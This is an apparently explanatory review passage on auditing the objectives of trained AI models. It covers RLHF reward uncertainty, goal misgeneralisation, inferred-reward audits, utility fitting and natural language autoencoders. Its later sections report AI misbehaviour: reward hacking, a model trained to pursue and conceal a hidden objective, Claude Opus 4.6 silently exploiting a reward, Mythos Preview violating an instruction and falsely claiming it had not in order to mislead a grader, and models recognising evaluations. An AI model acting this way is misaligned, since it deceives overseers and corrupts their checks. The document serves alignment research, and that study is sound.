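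In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used reward uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect, rather than to penalise uncertain rewards. They added 100 small output networks to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the system requested a comparison of the two whose predicted preference varied most across the ensemble. A large reward model simulated the human choices. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched standard RLHF with 200,000, though part of the gain came from updating the policy and the reward model continuously.

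Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, address training methods that score each answer relative to others in its group. In their example, a verbose answer wrongly gets 20 and a good one gets 8, while the group average is 9. Training therefore encourages the bad answer and discourages the good one. Their method predicts an interval for each reward and multiplies the answer's influence on training by

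S / (S + N)

where S is the variance due to real differences in the group and N is the noise variance implied by the width of the interval. If N is nine times S, the answer keeps 10% of its influence. The group average remains 9, however, so training still discourages the good answer.

The experiments tested only reward predictions on existing data, where the method outperformed the alternatives on all three data sets. Pan and colleagues leave full tests in reinforcement learning to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy's answers drift from the calibration data, which is when over-optimisation is most likely.

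### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move from the original model, given the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

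K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7 and the gain is at most 4.2σ. A larger K cannot raise this limit, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 12%.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons without any information about the rewards, so it does not cover the DeepMind method, which chooses new questions based on earlier answers.

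### What an auditor gains and loses

If developers record the mean score, uncertainty and penalty for every answer used in training, an auditor can see which topics or styles had uncertain rewards and whether the policy moved towards them. Mistakes shared by the whole ensemble will not appear in these records, so the auditor should also score the finished model's answers with a reward model that had separate pretraining. Simple counts can also reveal changes that every ensemble member scores highly, such as a rise from 8% to 50% in the share of answers that contain lists.

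The KL between the trained and original models limits how much behaviour can have changed. If the original model gives a certain kind of answer with probability q and the trained one with probability p, then

KL ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million prompts, a trained model with a KL divergence of 1 from the original could give that answer up to about 9.5% of the time, and one with a KL divergence of 13.8 could give it every time. A KL limit is therefore weak protection against rare harms. It also applies only to prompts like those on which developers measured the KL.

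The finished policy has no reward distribution to inspect. During training, an answer with a reward of 5 and no uncertainty produces the same signal as one with a mean reward of 8 and an uncertainty penalty of 3, so the policy cannot learn from the reward alone which answers were uncertain. It also has no built-in incentive to ask a question or defer when the reward model's uncertainty would be high. As with any model trained by RLHF, its behaviour may not match the reward model's scores. The reward model's distribution covers only the score of each answer, not the trade-offs behind it.

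A reward model's uncertainty is easier to audit if the model stays in use after training. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model chooses every answer that users see, so an auditor can change its uncertainty estimates and check whether the choices change. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a posterior from a few examples supplied at run time, so an auditor could change those examples as well.

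Some training methods adjust the policy directly to fit human comparisons, without a separate reward model whose uncertainty developers could estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods over-optimise along the same curve as methods that use a separate reward model. An auditor of a model trained this way has no record of reward uncertainty and has to infer the objective from the model itself.

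## Auditing the objective of a model trained end to end

Developers usually know which reward they used to train a model, and an auditor can ask them for it. But that reward does not determine the finished model's objective, because several objectives can produce the same score during training but different behavior afterwards. The auditor therefore has to infer the objective from the model's outputs, its internal activity, or both.

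### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

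The reward contained no mistake. "Collect the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same score in every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Suppose an auditor gives each goal a prior probability of one half and watches the agent play the training levels. Both goals predict the same runs, so the posterior stays at one half however long the auditor watches. Watching one level with the coin in the middle would almost settle which goal the agent has. If the designers had listed both goals and given the agent a posterior over them, that posterior would have shown the same even split, and a reader could have noticed the ambiguity before the coin was moved.

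Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, which might look like partial success. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only better avoidance of monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent could handle coins anywhere after training with them spread over the last fifth of the level. But developers can vary only the features they have thought of. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an auditor who decoded the estimate of future reward could have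 mispredicted what the agent would do.

### Inferring a reward from outputs before and after training

The most developed attempt to compute a posterior over a language model's objective is the Alignment Auditor (Bou et al., ICLR 2026). Bou and colleagues trained the models themselves so that they could check the posterior against a known reward. They used RLHF to make open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters produce less toxic text. The reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score, which took the place of human judgments. In six of the smaller models, roughly 12% to 26% of continuations of a set of high-risk prompts were toxic before this training. Afterwards, the share was 2% or less in most of the six.

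The inference treats the detoxified model's text in each pair as the preferred one. It uses the same formula as the delivery robot's update, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Each text is a continuation of about 20 tokens. Its features, φ, are the internal states of a frozen language model, averaged over the text.

The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with variational inference, as AVRIL does. An optimiser fits a bell curve with a separate mean and variance for every weight. In the main version, they divide the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

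Because the formula uses only the difference between the two texts' rewards, the method infers only what RLHF changed, not everything the model pursues. If both versions flatter the user equally, no pair provides evidence about flattery, and the weight for flattery stays near the prior, as the weight for lava did in inverse reward design. The auditor also needs the earlier version of the model, which a company may not release.

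### How well the inferred reward predicts

Bou and colleagues report the following results for the two Llama models. They include a second experiment, in which a model of helpfulness replaced the toxicity classifier. AUC is the probability that the inferred reward is higher for a randomly chosen good text than for a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
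|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 score for single texts | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The inferred reward contains information about the real one, but it ranks about a quarter of the pairs wrongly. A larger model helps much more with toxicity than with helpfulness, which is harder to define.

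As a measure of calibration, Bou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.053 for pairs from the smaller model on toxicity. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Each wrongly ranked pair has a squared gap of at least 0.25, because its stated probability is on the wrong side of one half. With 24.8% of pairs ranked wrongly, the Brier score should be at least 0.062. The published Brier score and error rate must therefore rest on different probabilities or different pairs. Rescaling the probabilities before calculating the Brier score could explain the discrepancy, but an auditor would want to know whether this happened before relying on either figure.

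As with the 64 learned features for Atari, no single weight can be read as a trade-off. An auditor can score example texts and see that insults lower the score, but cannot look up how much helpfulness the model would give up for a little less toxicity. The experiments also do not test whether the method could recover such a trade-off, because the known reward in each case was the output of a single classifier rather than a stated balance between two goals.

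### One round or five

Bou and colleagues argue that updating in rounds systematically reduces non-identifiability. Their measure is the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance. For a bell curve with a separate variance for each weight, this is the sum of the logarithms of the variances:

log-determinant = log σ₁² + log σ₂² + log σ₃² + …

A lower number means a narrower posterior. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the number was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs was about the same (76.0% and 75.2%), while the AUC for single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

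Exact Bayesian updating would not produce such a gap from the same data. If the delivery robot's owner takes the slow route a second time, the probabilities for w = 1, 5 and 20 become 0.023, 0.273 and 0.704, whether the robot processes the two walks together or one after the other. Updating multiplies the likelihoods, so their order and grouping don't affect the result.

Bou and colleagues do not state whether the single-round run used all the pairs or only one round's share. If it used a fifth of them, the result shows that more data narrow a posterior, which is true of almost any method. If it used all of them, the exact posterior is the same for both runs, so the gap comes from the approximation or the optimiser. Each of the five rounds had its own 3,000 optimisation steps, so the sequential run may have had 15,000 steps while the single-round run had 3,000. With a bell-shaped likelihood,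 even an approximation with separate variances would give the same widths whether the data came in one round or five. The comparison is therefore no evidence that dividing the data into rounds reduces ambiguity. A second single-round run, with the same pairs and 15,000 steps, would show how much of the gap remains.

The change can also look small or large depending on the measure. This Llama model's internal states have 2,048 coordinates, each with its own weight, so a drop of 701 in the log-determinant means that each weight's standard deviation is about 16% smaller on average. The volume of the region that the posterior covers shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵², because small reductions multiply across so many dimensions. The number of dimensions also affects comparisons between models. Bou and colleagues treat the 8-billion-parameter model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign of a better-identified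 reward. But that model has 4,096 coordinates, so its average per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. If both started from the same prior, the larger model's individual weights are less certain on average.

### When a narrow bell curve hides an ambiguity

A more serious problem is that separate variances cannot represent the kind of ambiguity the audit is meant to measure. Suppose the delivery robot's camera and radar always agree, the weight on each sensor has a prior variance of 1, and the owner's behaviour determines the sum of the weights to within a standard deviation of 0.1. The data then contain no information about how the penalty is divided between the sensors.

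| Quantity | Prior standard deviation | Exact posterior | Bell curve with separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the camera | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the radar | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Difference between the two weights | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Under the exact posterior, the difference between the weights is as uncertain as it was at the start, but the approximation makes it look as if the data have almost settled it. The optimiser has to fit a long, thin, diagonal region with a shape that cannot tilt, so it ends up with a small one that fits inside. The log-determinant then falls even though the ambiguity between the sensors has not changed.

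Coordinates of a language model's internal states overlap heavily, so the same distortion is likely in the Alignment Auditor. Bou and colleagues regard the steady fall of the log-determinant as direct evidence that non-identifiability is decreasing, but their approximation could produce that fall by itself. Because the reward is a weighted sum and the likelihood requires no planning, an auditor could use MCMC to draw joint samples from the posterior with little computation, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari, and compare their spread with the widths the approximation gives.

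### Detecting planted markers

The posterior can also flag texts for which the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether three signals could distinguish the resulting outputs from ordinary ones.

| Signal | AUC for detecting marked outputs |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier applied to the output | 0.55–0.58 |
| Average reward under the posterior | 0.63–0.71 |
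| Variance of the reward under the posterior | 0.86–0.88 |

The variance works much better than the other two signals, and a point estimate of the reward could not provide it. What it detects becomes clearer from its formula:

Var[R] = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + σ₃²φ₃² + …

The researchers had shifted and scaled the coordinates so that an average text has φ = 0. If all the variances were equal, this sum would be a constant times the squared distance of a text from the average text, and would contain no information about the reward. The variance correlates at 0.989 with a standard measure of distance from the training texts. The signal therefore seems to reflect mainly how unusual a text is, and a plain distance, computed without any posterior, might detect the markers about as well.

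That comparison would be a harder test than the toxicity classifier, which wasn't designed to detect irrelevant keywords. A warning about unfamiliar text is still useful to an auditor because an inferred reward is least reliable on such text, but the warning doesn't show that the audited model has learned a shortcut.

### Training a new model on the inferred reward

In their last and most practical test, Bou and colleagues used the average inferred reward to retrain the original model and compared the outcome with training on the real toxicity classifier. With the posterior from round two or later, toxicity fell by a similar amount and the text stayed fluent. With the posterior from round one, the model learned to hack the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" to avoid toxic words.

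The first-round reward behind the failed run could have looked acceptable on held-out pairs. An auditor who measures only ranking accuracy would not see what happens when a new model optimises the inferred reward hard. In the successful runs, the later rewards were good enough to reproduce the detoxification on similar prompts. But in CoinRun, two different objectives can produce the same behaviour on similar levels, so matching behaviour does not prove that the inferred reward is the audited model's objective.

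Earlier work by some of the same researchers points to a related difficulty. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered a single reward instead of a posterior from detoxified models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They searched for the reward that separates the detoxified outputs from the original ones by the widest margin. If x is the amount by which the better text outscores the worse one, the penalty is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative. Ranking a pair correctly by 3 points therefore reduces the total penalty by 3, while ranking it wrongly by 3 points adds 6.

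The inferred rewards classified texts as toxic or harmless with an accuracy of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Both agreed with human labels slightly better than the reward used to train the models, so they must differ from that reward. This complicates the audit because an auditor also needs to recover the training reward's errors, which a model may have learned to exploit. An inferred reward can be more accurate on human labels by omitting those errors.

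Joselowitz and colleagues also tried a miniature version with 500 sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]". The inferred reward identified 90% of the target cases, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. Adding toxic examples improved the result, while adding harmless ones made it worse. An auditor would therefore do better collecting a few informative contrasts than many similar, acceptable outputs.

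### Exchange rates fitted to a model's choices

None of these rewards answers the question that the town council asked about the delivery robot, which was how much of one thing it would give up for another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such trade-offs in language models directly. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility to each outcome in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

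P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard function that converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. The fitted utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. To obtain exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of different quantities N of the same good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calculation valued one life in Japan at roughly ten lives in the United States.

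Such a number is far easier to interpret than an embedding weight, but the logarithm makes it unstable. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between the fitted constants gives a rate of about 10, and a gap of 3.0 gives about 20. Small shifts in how often a model picks one option can therefore double the exchange rate.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that preferences measured from language models' answers depend heavily on how the question is presented, including whether the model may answer that two options are equal. When ties aren't allowed, a model that consistently breaks them in one direction can appear to have a strong preference. An auditor who reports an exchange rate between two outcomes should therefore vary the wording, the order and the permitted answers, and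 give the range of results. The auditor could also check whether a model that states a trade-off in a questionnaire acts on it when carrying out a task.

### Searching for a planted objective

To fit a reward, an auditor must first decide which features or outcomes to consider. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied the harder case in which the auditor does not know what to look for in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective.

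*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the planted objective works in a later copy of the model. That copy's training data included documents about an invented academic study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models in RLHF supposedly share. They include a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and, more harmfully, an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The common motive behind these behaviors is to do whatever a reward model would score highly.

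A reward inferred from this model's outputs might correctly include a positive weight on chocolate, but it would list the 47 habits as separate tastes, with no sign that one motive connects them. Someone who knows the motive is better able to predict the model's behavior, because they can check the five preferences left out of the second stage of training and ask what the model would do if it were told about a new flaw in reward models.

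### Translating internal activity into text

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network. Until recently, its main tools split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that an expert then had to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text directly. It consists of two copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activity at one layer for one token, a list of numbers h, and writes a short description z.
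2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction.

The reconstructor's only input is the description, so the description must contain the information needed to reconstruct the activity. The trained systems score 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activity and 1 is the score for perfect reconstruction.

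This training does not require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that they contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, for example quoting a sentence that does not appear in it. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often correct. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but has no such check for a claim about the model's objective, which is the kind an audit needs.

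Editing the NLA's descriptions of a model's activity provides a partial substitute. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was asked for a random odd number and given a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activity at a single token. The model then gave odd answers much more often. A random change had less effect.

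This is the belief-editing test applied to a large commercial model. It went better than Okcu and colleagues' attempts on gpt-oss-20b, but it is not yet dependable. In a similar experiment, attempts to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

### How often the new tools find the motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model with the planted objective to an automated auditor, a Claude model that could question it and use various tools. The auditor succeeded if its report identified the common motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor noticed chocolate in a recipe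 and then found descriptions of the model's activity that referred to known biases of reward models.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind. If one run would uncover the motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a run without a finding lowers the probability only to 46%. Twenty independent runs without a finding would lower it to about 4%, but runs of the same auditor on the same model are not independent. A real investigation would also produce false alarms, and there would be no answer key to show which reports were right.

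The result also depends on the choice of layer. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the common motive. The researchers knew from earlier work that a layer just before the midpoint was more promising, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to search for a suitable layer. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that the auditor found. Access to data could matter more than any tool. When the auditor could search only the early training data, it often found the documents about the invented study almost immediately.

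### Models that recognise a test

Every method that infers an objective from behaviour assumes that behaviour in the audit resembles behaviour in use. Evidence from NLAs suggests this may be false. In a test of whether Claude destroys files while writing code, NLA descriptions of its internal activity mentioned being evaluated in 16% of cases, although its written output never did. The figure was 26% on a widely used set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users.

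Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these measurements by rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary requests, which tended to reduce the references. They also shifted the model's internal activity towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the references changed in the expected direction. The percentages are useful for comparisons but are not probabilities that the model would assign. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned an evaluation, so examining a different number of tokens would have given a different figure.

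A model's ability to recognise tests could confound an audit in the same way as the position of the coin. If the model behaves well only when a prompt looks like an evaluation, pairs collected from evaluation prompts will support a reward that looks safe, and collecting more of them will narrow the posterior around that reward. The evidence again has to be varied, with some coming from real use or from prompts that the model's internal activity does not mark as a test.

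### Interpretability in working audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

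In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. This comes close to reading an objective from a model that people use, but it concerns one episode. The descriptions do not quantify how much the model values a good grade relative to following instructions, or how likely it is to do the same elsewhere.

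The largest interpretability teams have given up complete explanations as their main short-term aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of that work aims to catch misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.

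Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, partly because reading outputs is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites a growing number of real incidents in which investigators need to know what a model was responding to when it acted.

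### What each kind of audit can reach

External audits have a decisive advantage over built-in posteriors because they apply to the models people actually use. An auditor can collect a chatbot's outputs without anyone redesigning it, and can also use the stronger methods if the developer grants access to the weights. Explicit reward posteriors exist mainly in research systems such as simulated robots, Minecraft assistants and prototype language agents.

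A built-in posterior covers only what the human wants, so it does not include aims that training has produced in the rest of the system. A language agent could keep an accurate, readable list of its user's goals, with sensible probabilities, and still put chocolate in every recipe because the network that writes the recipes learned to. Nothing in the list would look wrong, so only an external audit could reveal the problem. This is less likely to happen when a simple, inspectable planner turns the posterior into actions, as in the delivery robot, and more likely when a trained network does so, as in the deployed version of AssistanceZero.

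An external audit rarely yields a number that an operator could use in a loss bound. The Alignment Auditor gives a distribution over weights, but the weights have no units and the distribution's width is doubtful. Utility fitting gives values with units, but those values can change with the format of the question. NLAs give readable hypotheses about motives, but no probabilities for them.

Which of these methods an outsider can use depends on their access to the model and its training data. A regulator with only a chat window can present a model with choices and fit utilities to its answers. Comparing outputs before and after RLHF requires the earlier model, training an NLA requires the weights, and searching for the source of a behaviour requires the training data. The fourth team in the hidden-objective experiment had only a chat window and did not find the objective.
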